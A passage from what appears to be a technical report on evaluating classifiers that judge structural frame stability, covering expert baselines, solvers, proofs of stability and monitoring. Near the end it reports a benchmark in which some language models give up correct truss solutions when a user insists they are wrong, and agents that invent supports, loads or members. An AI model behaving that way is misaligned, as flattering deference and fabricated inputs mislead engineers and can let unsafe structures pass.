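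A tester can tell these two networks apart by editing the drawing. If the tester adds a diagonal to the quadrilateral and that makes the structure stable, the first network still answers "unstable" and the second changes its answer. The tester can use the rank test to find the correct answer after every edit, but has no agreed correct heatmap to compare a network's heatmap with.

Zhang and colleagues list three things that the network has to learn. Each could be tested by changing one relevant detail of a structure and comparing the network's classifications of the two versions, but they report no such tests.

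| What the network has to grasp | Edit | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Hinges let bars turn, rigid joints do not | Make one corner of a hinged square rigid | Changes to "stable" |
| Attaching a joint by two bars does not affect stability | Add a new hinge on two bars that are not in line | No change |
| A hinged triangle is stable, a hinged quadrilateral is not | Add a diagonal to a hinged quadrilateral | Changes to "stable" |

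Heatmaps can still suggest which edits to try. If the bright area lies over a title block or in an empty corner, the tester can remove the title block or fill the corner and see whether the classification changes. The tester should redraw the whole frame in the same drawing program as the original, because painting a bar out of a finished picture may leave faint marks or a gap in a hinge symbol, and the network could respond to those instead of the missing bar.

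## Comparing the classifier with engineers

Engineers who check drawings also miss mechanisms, so a classifier that makes errors could still be as good as an office's current check. To find out, the office needs an expert baseline, which is the accuracy of qualified engineers on the same cases under stated conditions. Most published measurements of engineers' errors concern related tasks, such as calculating, sketching and inspecting. They give an idea of how reliable people are, but an office will usually have to measure the baseline itself.

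### The gap to expert judgement

The gap between a classifier and expert judgement is the difference between their error rates on the same structures. Zhang and colleagues assumed that experts would score 100% to get their 6.3-point gap, and did not measure the experts' error rate. Experts may well score close to 100% on such small frames, but ten structures would have been too few to establish this, even with a panel of engineers.

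Many tests of image models have no measured human baseline either. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduce tests in which models answer questions about pictures. It found no human baseline in 52 of the reports, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

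Viewing conditions can determine whether people or models score higher. Kang and colleagues gave people 960 of the questions, each with two possible answers. People answered 66.9% correctly when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people who saw the picture briefly, but only 6 scored higher than people who had unlimited time.

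One of the tests asks about small details in large pictures, and the published human accuracy on it is 98.95%. Participants in a study by Kang and colleagues reached at most 60.6% on a sample of 96 questions from it. The comparison is approximate because these participants had fewer answers to choose from, which should have helped them, and saw each picture at a fixed size on the screen, which probably did not help.

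Most of the participants were members of the public recruited online, so these percentages are not estimates for engineers. Viewing conditions probably affect engineers too. An engineer given ten seconds and a 256-pixel image may miss a hinge that they would find on the original drawing. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the distinction between performance and competence. A low score may reflect how the tester presented the task rather than what the person or machine can do.

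### Designing a fair comparison

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that machine learning researchers have lacked a standard way to measure human performance when comparing people with models. To compare a stability classifier with engineers, the tester has to decide who takes part, what they see and how to score them.

The participants should be engineers whom the office would allow to check a real drawing. Lecturers in structural mechanics would probably do better than these engineers, and students worse. The engineers and the classifier should judge the same structures from the locked test set. The engineers should not know the labels, the classifier's answers or the proportion of mechanisms. Someone who knows that half the drawings show mechanisms will probably look harder for them than someone who expects 20 in 1,000.

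The engineers' time and tools should match the job the classifier would do. If it would replace a quick look at a drawing, the engineers should get the original drawing, be able to zoom in, and have as much time as a quick look normally takes. If it would replace an analysis, they should get their usual software as well. Their errors will then come mainly from entering the structure incorrectly, as they do in practice. The tester can run both versions if the report gives the results separately.

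The labels should come from the rank test. If the tester used the engineers' majority opinion instead, the majority would be right by definition.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what a developer should publish about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. These recommendations would also suit tests of a stability classifier.

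The tester also has to decide how much worse than the engineers the classifier may be, with one margin for false-stable errors and another for false alarms. Both margins need to be set before the results are in, because otherwise the tester could widen them until the classifier passes.

Suppose that the engineers and the classifier each judge 400 unstable structures. Both miss 4 of them, the classifier alone misses another 12, and the engineers alone miss another 8. The false-stable rates are therefore 4% for the classifier and 3% for the engineers. The four shared errors cancel out, so the difference depends only on the 20 structures that one missed and the other did not. If the classifier alone misses x of n structures and the engineers alone miss y, then

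standard error of the difference ≈ √(x + y) / n.

The standard error here is √20/400, or 1.1 percentage points. The upper limit on the difference, at 95% confidence, is 1 + 1.645 × 1.1, or 2.8 points. The classifier therefore passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 2. An office that encounters 20 mechanisms a year and accepts a 3-point margin accepts up to 0.6 more missed mechanisms a year, before any later check.

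This calculation treats the engineers as a single judge, although some are better than others. If their miss rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, this variation gives the average of a nine-engineer panel a standard error of 1 percentage point (3/√9), which showing each engineer more structures does not reduce.

Comparing the classifier with engineers is impractical when the requirement is very strict. In the earlier example, a classifier used as the sole check could have a false-stable rate of at most 0.05%. Suppose that the margin is also 0.05 percentage points, that the classifier and the engineers are equally accurate, and that on one unstable structure in 1,000, exactly one of the two is wrong. The tester would need about 11,000 unstable structures for an even chance of showing that the classifier is worse than the engineers by less than the margin. At two minutes per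 structure, one engineer would need about 360 hours to classify them. Testing the classifier directly against exact labels takes 5,990 structures and doesn't require engineers to classify them.

### Errors in calculating and checking

Researchers have measured how often people make mistakes in the small steps of structural design. In *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks*, Melchers (1989) combined such error rates in a model of a complete design task, and the model agreed reasonably well with a survey of people doing the whole task.

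Stewart (1992), *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, reports that engineering students got 1.28% of one-step calculations wrong by more than 2.5%, and that the rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that rate, someone who works out 2j − 3 by hand, which takes two steps, would make an arithmetic slip about 2.6% of the time. When professional engineers read values from a design chart, 2.0% of their readings were off by more than 3%. These surveys did not test the separate skill of seeing that a frame can lean.

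Stewart also simulated the design of a concrete beam by a designer who rechecks any result that looks unreasonable. The table gives the average number of errors per 1,000 designs.

| Type of step | Before rechecking | After rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 |
| Reading a value from a table | 50 | 35 |
| Reading a value from a chart | 18 | 2 |
| Choosing reinforcing bars from a list | 12 | 12 |
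| Total | 285 | 76 |

In the simulation, rechecking removed 87% of the calculation errors but only 30% of the errors in reading tables. This is probably because a slip in a calculation often produces an absurd beam, while reading the neighbouring entry in a table produces a plausible one. Engineers may also overlook a frame with its diagonal in the wrong square, because it too looks plausible. The simulation depends on Stewart's assumptions about which results a designer would find unreasonable, so it is better evidence of which kinds of error survive rechecking than of how many do.

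Engineers' checks also have error rates. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, studied self-checking by designers, detailed checks by independent engineers, and more general checks by engineers. They modelled how the size of an error, the time available and the checker's experience affect the result. Practising engineers supplied the data on independent and general checks, but the data on self-checking came from students' examination answers.

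de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a beam in a concrete office building. Without any checking, 78% of the designs were free of errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and review by a superior raised it to 89%. De Haan and colleagues warn that their error rates are partly subjective, and that the model can compare design processes but cannot supply absolute failure rates. Even so, an expert baseline needs to specify whether it measures an engineer's first answer, the answer after a second look, or the answer that leaves the office after review. A classifier might beat the first and fall well short of the last.

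### Understanding and inspection

Some tests are closer to judging a frame by eye. In the 1970s, Brohn and Cowan gave civil engineering students drawings of plane structures and asked them to sketch the bending moment diagrams, which show how strongly the loads bend each part. They concluded that the average student was less able than anyone should expect. Brohn later used a 20-item test of structural understanding in a 15-year study, in which graduates joining the engineering firm Ove Arup were the control group.

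May and Johnson (2008), in *The Teaching of Structural Analysis*, report that Brohn had given graduates the same test for over 30 years. The average score was around 25%, and results had declined in recent years. Brohn (2021), in *Structural behaviour revisited*, still called on universities to improve matters.

Sketching a bending moment diagram without calculation requires some of the same understanding as recognising a mechanism, because the engineer has to work out how the parts hold one another in place. Sketching is usually harder, though, and many graduates who could not sketch the moments in a frame with several supports would still see at once that a hinged square can lean. The tests also measured new graduates rather than experienced engineers. The 25% score is therefore a good reason not to assume that anyone with an engineering degree would score 100% on recognising mechanisms,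 but it can't be used to estimate how well experts would do.

Experienced people also disagree with one another. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) describes an experiment in which 49 state bridge inspectors carried out ten inspection tasks on seven bridges. In routine inspections, they gave the same part of a bridge up to five different condition ratings. The study predicts that 68% of ratings will fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. In closer visual inspections, inspectors were unlikely to find the specific defects that such inspections are meant to detect. Ratings appeared to vary with the light, the inspectors' eyesight, how rushed they were and their fear of traffic.

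Engineers might disagree much less about mechanisms than about cracks or condition ratings. Finding cracks from an access platform is a different task from reading a drawing, and a condition rating is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a frame either has a free motion or does not. Still, the results of a study that compared a classifier with only one or two engineers could vary widely depending on which engineers it included.

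### A roof that passed its reviews

On 23 April 1988, part of the roof of a new supermarket in Burnaby, British Columbia, collapsed minutes after the opening ceremony. The roof was also a car park, and 20 cars fell into the shop. *Part I* (Klein, 1990) reports that 21 people were injured and nobody died, largely because staff and the mayor had begun moving customers away when they heard the structure cracking.

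The beam that failed was 24 inches deep and weighed 76 pounds per foot. The designers had originally chosen a beam of 104 pounds per foot, then switched to the lighter one by mistake. The lighter beam would have been too small even with proper sideways support, which it lacked. Where a beam of this type passes over a column, its lower edge is in compression and can buckle sideways unless something holds it. Extending the lower bars of the roof joists to the beam would have held that edge in place. The extensions would have cost extra, and the engineers decided that the columns did not need them.

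When another beam sagged by about two inches in November 1987, the owners brought in a second engineering firm, which agreed with the repairs. In March 1988 the supermarket company asked the same firm to review the whole building. The reviewers found two beams too weak, including the one that later failed. The next day, the owners heard that no repair was necessary because of a certificate from the steel mill. It gave the steel's strength as 55,700 pounds per square inch, compared with 44,000 in the design. The reviewers concluded that the beams were at least 26% stronger than specified, and one of them called the news "a blessing for all concerned".

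Stronger steel is no stiffer, so it does little to prevent a slender part from buckling. In *Supermarket Roof Collapse in Burnaby, British Columbia, Canada*, Jones and Nathan (1990) attribute the collapse mainly to the undersized beam and too little resistance to buckling, both in the beam's compressed edge and in the beam and column together. Kirkey writes in *1988 Station Square Collapse aka Save-on Foods Collapse aka Cave-in-Foods* that a disciplinary panel faulted the engineers for not noticing during their review that sideways supports were missing.

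The roof buckled under load, so it was not a mechanism in the sense used here, and the beam's edge moved out of the plane shown in a side view. A classifier of plane frames would have had no basis for labeling it unstable. The case is more relevant to how a second check can fail. The reviewers made miscalculations similar to the designers', then withdrew a correct warning after receiving a reassuring number about something else. A classifier's answer of "stable" could reassure an engineer in the same way.

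### Scoring below, level with or above engineers

The office should be concerned if a classifier does worse than engineers on easy structures, because larger frames are made of the same triangles and quadrilaterals. The network of Zhang and colleagues classified at least one small frame as stable in some pictures and unstable in others, depending on the frame's size, angle or position. An engineer who can see that a frame is braced gives the same answer when the picture is rotated.

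Such a failure does not prove that the classifier would also do badly on complex structures. In the picture tests of Kang and colleagues, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when the people had as much time as they wanted. In one of these questions, which concerned a small detail, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, while at most two of five people did. Some tasks that are hard for people are evidently easy for models. But most of an office's drawings show ordinary frames, and success on unusual ones would not make up for missing a mechanism in an ordinary one.

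Matching the engineers' average is limited evidence of safety, because two checks with the same false-stable rate can miss different mechanisms. For example, engineers may tend to overlook a missing bar in a crowded drawing, while a network may classify a plain hinged square as stable because the drawing uses an unfamiliar hinge symbol. The tester should therefore compare the errors structure by structure, which also shows how many mechanisms both would miss.

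A classifier can also repeat one error across many projects. Suppose that a supplier's standard frame contains a mechanism, that 50 offices check drawings of it, and that engineers and the classifier both miss 1% of mechanisms. If 50 engineers check the frame independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one misses the mechanism, but almost all the others will notice it and can warn the supplier. If the offices use copies of one classifier on nearly identical drawings, there may be a 1% chance that every copy misses the mechanism and a 99% chance that none does. The average number of misses is 0.5 in both cases, but if the classifier misses the mechanism, no office will know to warn the supplier.

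The contrast is less sharp in practice, because engineers learn from the same textbooks and can repeat one another's mistakes, as the reviewers in Burnaby did, and a network may give different answers to slightly different drawings. A shared error also has an advantage, because once somebody finds it, the developer can correct every copy of the network, although the corrected network then needs a new test.

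Only exact labels can show that a classifier surpasses engineers on complex structures because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, experts cannot judge such structures by eye. If a panel labelled a set of complex frames by eye and got 90% of them right, a perfect classifier would score 90% against the panel's labels, while a network that copied every label, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

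Even with exact labels, the result of the comparison would depend on the engineers' tools, because engineers with software can run the exact calculation themselves. A classifier that beats engineers who work by eye would be useful mainly for scans and sketches.

### Testing engineers and models together

If engineers will see the classifier's answer before they decide, the office needs to know how accurate they are with it. Scoring the engineers and the classifier separately doesn't measure this, because engineers may accept wrong advice or ignore good advice. Medical researchers already test people with such advice. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* covers studies of clinicians with and without machine learning advice, and groups the studies' design choices into setup, participants, experimental design, sample of cases and statistics.

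Each engineer could judge the stability of half the test structures alone and the other half with the classifier's answer. Different engineers should get different halves, so that every structure is judged both with and without the classifier's answer but no engineer sees it twice. The tester then separates the cases the classifier got right from those it got wrong.

Suppose that engineers working alone detect 95% of mechanisms. With the classifier's advice, they detect 99% of those it correctly classifies as unstable, but only 70% of those it wrongly classifies as stable. If the classifier's false-stable rate is 6.3%, the engineers' miss rate falls from 5% to 2.8%. If the false-stable rate is 20%, their miss rate rises to 6.8%. In this example, the advice increases the miss rate when the false-stable rate is above about 14%.

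The effect of wrong advice is hard to measure when the classifier is good, because an engineer might judge 100 mechanisms and receive only one wrong "stable". The tester can add structures that the classifier is known to misclassify, but it is better to scatter a few of these among many correctly classified ones and use more engineers. Engineers who see many obvious errors will stop trusting the advice, and the test would then underestimate how much they rely on it in ordinary work.

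Some evidence suggests that relying on software could be a problem. May and Johnson warn that analysis software can give engineers a false sense of security, so that they do not check their models and results adequately. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students. Unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 improved the students' results on practice problems but lowered their scores by 17% in a later exam without it. A version with teaching safeguards largely prevented the loss. Apostolakis and colleagues also report that 84.2% of students surveyed in a 2026 mechanics course at Boston University agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct.

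May and Johnson's warning is a professional judgement, the trial measured learning, and the survey measured confidence. An office cannot work out from these how often a practising engineer would accept a wrong "stable" classification, so it needs the joint test. The survey suggests that asking engineers whether they can spot the classifier's mistakes would be a poor substitute for that test.

Just as an engineer may rely on a language model, the model may defer to the engineer, because it receives whatever the engineer types. An image classifier like that of Zhang and colleagues receives only the picture, so an engineer's opinion cannot change its answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, published in October 2026, Apostolakis and colleagues tested the effect of what a user types on the same thirteen models that had solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of its truss problems. In one test, a student insisted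 that correct work was wrong, said that friends, a professor and the textbook all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
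| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon solved the problems almost equally well, but Sol failed to confirm correct work in 22% of cases and Argon in 1.5%. A model can also fail to confirm a solution because it cannot solve the problem. On problems the models had solved themselves, Argon had the lowest rejection rate (1.6%) and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, had the highest (50.0%).

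The benchmark tests tutoring, not engineering practice. A program wrote the students' solutions as neat, numbered steps and nearly always put any error in one of the first two, so the high detection rates would probably be lower on real calculations. The researchers ran each model once per task and compared the models only with one another, so even a score of 97.0% does not show whether a model is better or worse than an engineer.

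An office that wants a language model to check stability could adapt the method by giving the model drawings of trusses with an engineer's wrong opinion, so that mechanisms are described as stable and stable trusses as mechanisms. As controls, it would give the model the same drawings with a neutral question. Running each version several times would separate the effect of the engineer's opinion from chance variation.

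## Combining the classifier with exact calculation and other checks

An office may not need a classifier if its engineers have the joints, bars and supports in a file, because an exact calculation will find any mechanism in the structure that file describes. A classifier is useful when the structure exists only as a drawing, when there are too many candidate structures to calculate, or when the office wants a check that does not depend on the engineer's model.

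### Choosing between a network and a solver

A solver is a program that does the exact calculation. The table compares a network with three kinds of solver.

| | Network on a drawing | Rank test | Pebble game | Finite element analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A picture | Joint positions, bars, joint types, supports | Which joints the bars connect | As for the rank test, plus materials, bar sizes and loads |
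| Time when the frame doubles in size | Unchanged for a fixed image size | Up to 8 times as long | About 2.2 times as long | Between these two, for most frames |
| Scope | Structures like the training examples | Small motions, in two or three dimensions | Plane frames of hinged bars | Motions, forces and deflections, in two or three dimensions |
| Typical failure | A wrong answer without warning | A wrong list of bars, or a badly chosen tolerance | Misses mechanisms that depend on parallel or aligned bars | A wrong model, or rounding errors |

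Finite element analysis divides a structure into simple elements and combines their stiffnesses into one matrix, which relates the movements of the joints to the loads. If the structure is a mechanism, some movement needs no force, so the matrix is singular and the equations have no unique solution. The program then normally stops with an error.

The pebble game uses only whole numbers. It applies Laman's condition. *Frictional rigidity percolation and minimal rigidity proliferation* (2018) states that a plane network of N joints is rigid without redundant bars if it has 2N − 3 bars and no group of k joints has more than 2k − 3 bars among them. Checking every group would take far too long, so the program gives each joint two pebbles, one for each direction it can move in, and adds the bars one at a time. If it can gather four pebbles at the two ends of a new bar, the bar is independent and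 the program removes one pebble. If it can gather only three, the bar is redundant. Three pebbles always remain for the movements of the whole frame, and each extra pebble represents one mechanism. For the two squares with both diagonals in the left one, the program starts with 12 pebbles and finds eight independent bars. This leaves four pebbles, so there is one mechanism, as in the rank test.

The pebble game ignores the positions of the joints, so it can make false-stable errors on ordinary rectangular frames. One example is the three-by-three block of hinged squares with a diagonal in each corner square and one in the centre. The block is a mechanism because the centre square can turn while the corner squares slide without turning and the other four squares lean. The pebble game labels it stable because the same bars would lock if the squares were slightly irregular. There are 126 ways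 to place five diagonals in this block. Of these, 45 are mechanisms, and the pebble game would label 17 of those mechanisms stable.

The pebble game's "unstable" answers are reliable, however. Moving joints into special positions can lower the rank of the matrix but never raise it above the value for general positions, so a frame that fails the pebble game also fails the rank test. An office can therefore run the pebble game first and the rank test only on the frames that pass, without losing any stable design. A neural network used as the first filter may reject some stable designs.

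Exact methods are rarely too slow for plane frames. Javerzat and Notarmuzi (2025), in *A fast algorithm for 2D Rigidity Percolation*, report that the time for the standard pebble game grows as N^1.15 in the hardest cases. Their exact method adds bars one at a time and updates the rigid parts after each addition, and its total time grows as N^1.02. They ran it on networks of more than 500 million joints, far more than any building frame has.

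The pebble game is only approximate for three-dimensional frames of hinged bars. *Algorithms for 3D rigidity analysis and a first order percolation transition* compares one version with a slower exact method and finds that the pebble game version works well on lattices with bars removed at random but much worse in some other cases. The rank test and finite element analysis do not have this limitation.

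### Errors in exact calculation

A solver gives the right answer for the model it receives, but that model may be wrong. *Detecting the Causes of Ill-Conditioning in Structural Finite Element Models* (Kannan, Hendry and colleagues, 2013) describes errors found in engineers' models of real projects. The researchers looked for models with a large condition number. This number measures how much a small change in the stiffness matrix can change the result. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, and a condition number of 10^10 can leave only six of them reliable. Oasys, which sells the software used in the study, advises caution above 10^10 and warns that results above 10^15 may have no accuracy.

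| Model | Mistake | Condition number before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof of an arts arena | Some beams could spin about their own axes | 10^17 | 10^5 |
| Steel connection | Bolts could spin in plates that had no stiffness against it | 10^20 | 10^8 |
| Glass façade | A panel rested on two corner springs instead of four | 10^12 | 10^8 |

The designers' model of the arena roof contained an unintended mechanism. They had modelled most members as simple bars and a few as beams that can also twist, and nothing stopped those beams from turning. A solver that reports such a mechanism is right about the model but raises a false alarm about the roof itself. The façade panel was very flexible but not a mechanism, so a plain test for mechanisms would have passed it.

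Rounding can also hide a mechanism. Kannan and colleagues explain that converting between coordinate systems can leave tiny values in the matrix instead of zeros. The program may then finish and report movements for a structure that has no resistance to them. To find the cause, they calculate the motions that meet the least resistance and colour the elements that move most. In the arena roof, this picked out 6 of about 850 elements.

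Some errors cannot be detected from the matrix. If the file contains a diagonal that is missing from the drawing, the frame in the file may be stable and have a low condition number. An ordinary linear analysis also omits buckling and slack cables unless the engineer adds a separate calculation for them.

### Answers that come with a proof

A solver can supply evidence for its answer, which another program or an engineer can check without trusting the solver. To prove that a frame is unstable, the solver lists movements, one for each joint, that together stretch no bar. In the two squares with both diagonals on the left, joints 3 and 6 rise together and the others stay still. The proof must also show that the frame changes shape rather than moving as a whole. One pair of joints whose distance apart changes is enough to show this, such as joints 2 and 6 here.

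Checking this proof takes one small sum per bar, which is much less work than finding the movement. A network could predict the movement, because a wrong prediction would fail the check. With decimal coordinates, the sums may be tiny rather than exactly zero, so the office has to set a tolerance in advance. The check also covers only small movements, so the flattened triangle would count as unstable.

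Many ordinary trusses have an equally simple proof of stability. A frame is stable if it can be built from a triangle by adding each further joint with two bars that are not in line. Any leftover bars are redundant. Compound trusses may not be buildable this way, and for them stability is proved by showing full rank.

A claim of full rank should come with a margin, because a matrix can have full rank and still be very close to losing it. Kannan and colleagues quote the theorem that gives the distance. The smallest relative change that makes a square matrix singular is 1/κ, where κ is its condition number. For the shallow timber arch with a span of 10 metres, applying this to the matrix of bar extensions gives

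margin = 1/κ = rise / half the span.

The arch with a rise of 10 centimetres has a margin of 2%, and the one with a rise of 1 centimetre has a margin of 0.2%. If the builders may set the top joint 2 centimetres too low, the uncertainty is 0.4%. The higher arch would remain stable under that error, but the lower one could end up flat or below its supports. A reviewer can test the statement "stable, with a margin of 2% against an uncertainty of 0.4%".

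The report should say which matrix the condition number of 50 belongs to, because the stiffness matrix of the same arch has a condition number of 2,500, the square of 50. The margin also concerns only free motion, and the higher arch would still snap through under its own weight.

### Three ways to combine them

A design program generates candidates, the classifier discards those it labels unstable, and an exact solver checks the rest. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are stable and that the classifier mislabels about 6% of each class. It passes 940 stable designs and 5,940 unstable ones to the solver, which removes the unstable ones. If each exact calculation takes a minute, the search takes about five days instead of 69. If each takes a hundredth of a second, checking all 100,000 takes only 17 minutes, so the classifier is hardly worth using.

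Because the solver tests only the "stable" answers, nobody finds the 60 stable designs that the classifier discarded. These may be the most valuable ones if the classifier tends to reject unusual-looking frames. Running the classifier on several hundred designs already known to be stable, including unusual ones, measures this loss better than sampling the discarded designs, because 1,000 discarded designs would contain fewer than one stable design on average. The solver can also still be wrong, for example if the candidate file includes a support that the site will not provide.

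**The classifier checks the drawing against the engineer's model.** The solver analyses the model, and the classifier analyses the drawing that will go to the builders. If the solver's result is "stable" and the classifier's is "unstable", the engineer compares the drawing with the model bar by bar, because running the solver again on the same model would give the same result.

This arrangement can catch a diagonal that is in the model but missing from the drawing. It also raises many false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 drawings lack a necessary bar and the classifier again errs 6% of the time, it flags nearly all five, along with about 60 sound drawings. It also does not show where the bar is missing.

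**A network reads the drawing and a solver tests the frame.** The network's output is then a list of parts that somebody can inspect:

1. The network finds the joints, bars, hinge symbols and supports.
2. A program converts them into coordinates and connections, and draws the result over the original.
3. An engineer corrects the overlay.
4. The solver tests the corrected frame and returns its proof.

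*Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) describes such a system for building floor plans. Fixed procedures first measure the lines in the PDF and work out the scale. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then interprets what the parts are. The output is a draft finite element model that an engineer can edit. *Image-Based Structural Analysis Using Computer Vision and LLMs* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for hand-drawn beam diagrams.

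If the network misreads one symbol in 1,000, about 10% of drawings with 100 symbols will contain at least one mistake. The kind of mistake matters more than the number. Leaving out a real bar can make a stable frame look unstable but can never make a mechanism look stable, whereas inventing a bar or overlooking a hinge can. The program should therefore omit doubtful bars, treat doubtful joints as hinges, and leave crossing bars unconnected unless the drawing shows otherwise. If the frame is stable on this cautious reading, it is still stable with the doubtful parts included. This works only if everything on the list is really in the drawing, which the engineer confirms in step 3.

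### When two checks miss the same mechanism

Adding a second check reduces the number of missed mechanisms by an amount that depends on how far the two checks fail together. Suppose that a classifier misses 6% of mechanisms and an engineer misses 5%. The share that both miss is

6% × (the share of the classifier's misses that the engineer also misses).

If the engineer's errors are independent of the classifier's, the engineer misses 5% of the mechanisms that the classifier misses, and the combined miss rate is 0.3%. If the engineer accepts half of those mechanisms, the combined rate is 3%, ten times as high. The table applies these rates to an office that meets 20 mechanisms a year.

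| Share of the classifier's misses that the engineer also misses | Combined miss rate | Average time between mechanisms that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 17 years |
| 20% | 1.2% | 4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 20 months |
| 83% | 5% | 1 year |

The engineer's own miss rate is 5% in every row, so testing the engineer and the classifier separately cannot show which row applies. In the last row, the classifier also misses every mechanism that the engineer misses, so it adds nothing. To estimate the share, a tester has to give both of them the same mechanisms. In a set of 1,000, the classifier would miss about 60. If the engineer also missed 30 of those, the combined miss rate would probably lie between about 2.2% and 3.8%.

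Checks tend to fail together when they share an input or a convention. If the network that reads a drawing misses a hinge, every calculation on the extracted frame contains the same mistake. A classifier trained on labels from the office's solver shares that solver's rule for crossing bars. The checks are more independent if the engineer works from the original drawing and sees the classifier's answer only after deciding.

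### Abstention and unfamiliar drawings

A classifier can abstain when its output is close to the cut-off and leave the decision to an engineer. Suppose it labels 60 of 1,000 mechanisms as stable, and 40 of those errors have outputs in a band around the cut-off. If the classifier abstains in that band, its false-stable rate falls from 6% to 2%. If a tenth of the office's 1,000 designs a year fall in the band, engineers have 100 more drawings to check each year. The other 20 errors have outputs far from the cut-off, and widening the band to include them could send most of the designs to the engineers.

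Setting the band sensibly requires calibrated outputs. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 97% of the structures it rates as 97% likely to be unstable really are unstable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep networks are often too confident when they are wrong.

A calibrated classifier loses its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose it was calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of stable and unstable structures, and an office uses it on structures of which 2% are unstable. In the test, an output of 97% means the odds that a structure is unstable are about 32 to 1. The office has to divide these odds by 49, because it has 49 stable structures for every unstable one, and this gives a probability of about 40%. The correction assumes that stable and unstable structures each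 look the same in the office's work as in the test.

Another reason for a classifier to abstain is that its output changes when the same drawing is rotated or shifted. Zhang, Tian and Zhang's network misclassified about 459 images of the ten new structures. Each structure had 729 images, so the network cannot have misclassified all the images of any one structure. If it had abstained whenever its outputs for a structure disagreed, it would have made no errors on these ten, but it would have left between one and all ten of them undecided. The rule cannot catch a structure that the network misclassifies in every position, and ten structures are too few to show how common those are.

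Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor for a network in use, and test them on a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether an input is within the operating domain. For structural drawings, it could reject a frame with too many joints or a drawing that contains cables. The second detects inputs unlike the training data, such as drawings with black hinges instead of red ones. The third uses the network's outputs or internal values to try to detect inputs that the network will get wrong.

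Detecting unfamiliar inputs is no substitute for detecting errors. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work which found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for a network's mistakes, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but barely present in the training data. The training data may cover a third sign adequately, but the network has still failed to learn it. A monitor that compares pictures with the training data could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it has no basis for flagging the third.

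A frame with its diagonal in the wrong square closely resembles the stable frames in the training data, so a monitor for unfamiliar drawings would probably not flag it. The office should therefore measure a monitor by the share of false-stable errors it catches and the share of correct answers it delays, not only by how well it separates old drawings from new ones.

Language models do not all abstain reliably either, as Yang and Wang found when they set them impossible mechanics problems.

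### Language models that write and run the analysis

Since 2025, several research groups have built systems in which a language model writes the input for a solver, which does the calculation. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) started with beams in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*. When they asked Llama 3.3 to calculate the support forces itself, its average accuracy was between 73% and 94% on beams supported at both ends, depending on the loads. On some beams with an overhanging end, it was right less than 10% of the time. When the same model instead wrote code for the analysis program OpenSeesPy, guided by worked examples, more than 99% of its answers were correct.

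Frames proved harder. In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.3 alone produced no working code for any of 20 plane frames. After they corrected its syntax by hand, some frames consisted of separate bays that shared no joints. They then divided the work among five agents, copies of the model with different instructions. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two models and added fixed checks between the steps. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to three dimensions.

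| System | Test | Correct runs | Errors that the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 8 types of beam problem | Over 99% | An invented support at a free end; a load spread over too long a stretch |
| Geng and colleagues, 2025 | 20 plane frames | 91% | Failures concentrated in the wider frames |
| Geng and colleagues, plane frames, 2026 | The same 20 frames | 99% | With other choices of model: duplicate members, missing loads, wrong floor heights |
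| Geng and colleagues, 3D frames, 2026 | 10 building frames | 90% | Missing loads, invented loads, wrong member sizes |

Some of these errors could hide a mechanism. An invented support did not affect the stability of the beams, which already had enough supports, but it could make a hanging triangle or an unbraced frame appear stable. In one variant of the 2026 plane-frame system, the model changed a valid coordinate to zero, which created a diagonal member that was not in the description. A false diagonal would make a leaning square pass the rank test.

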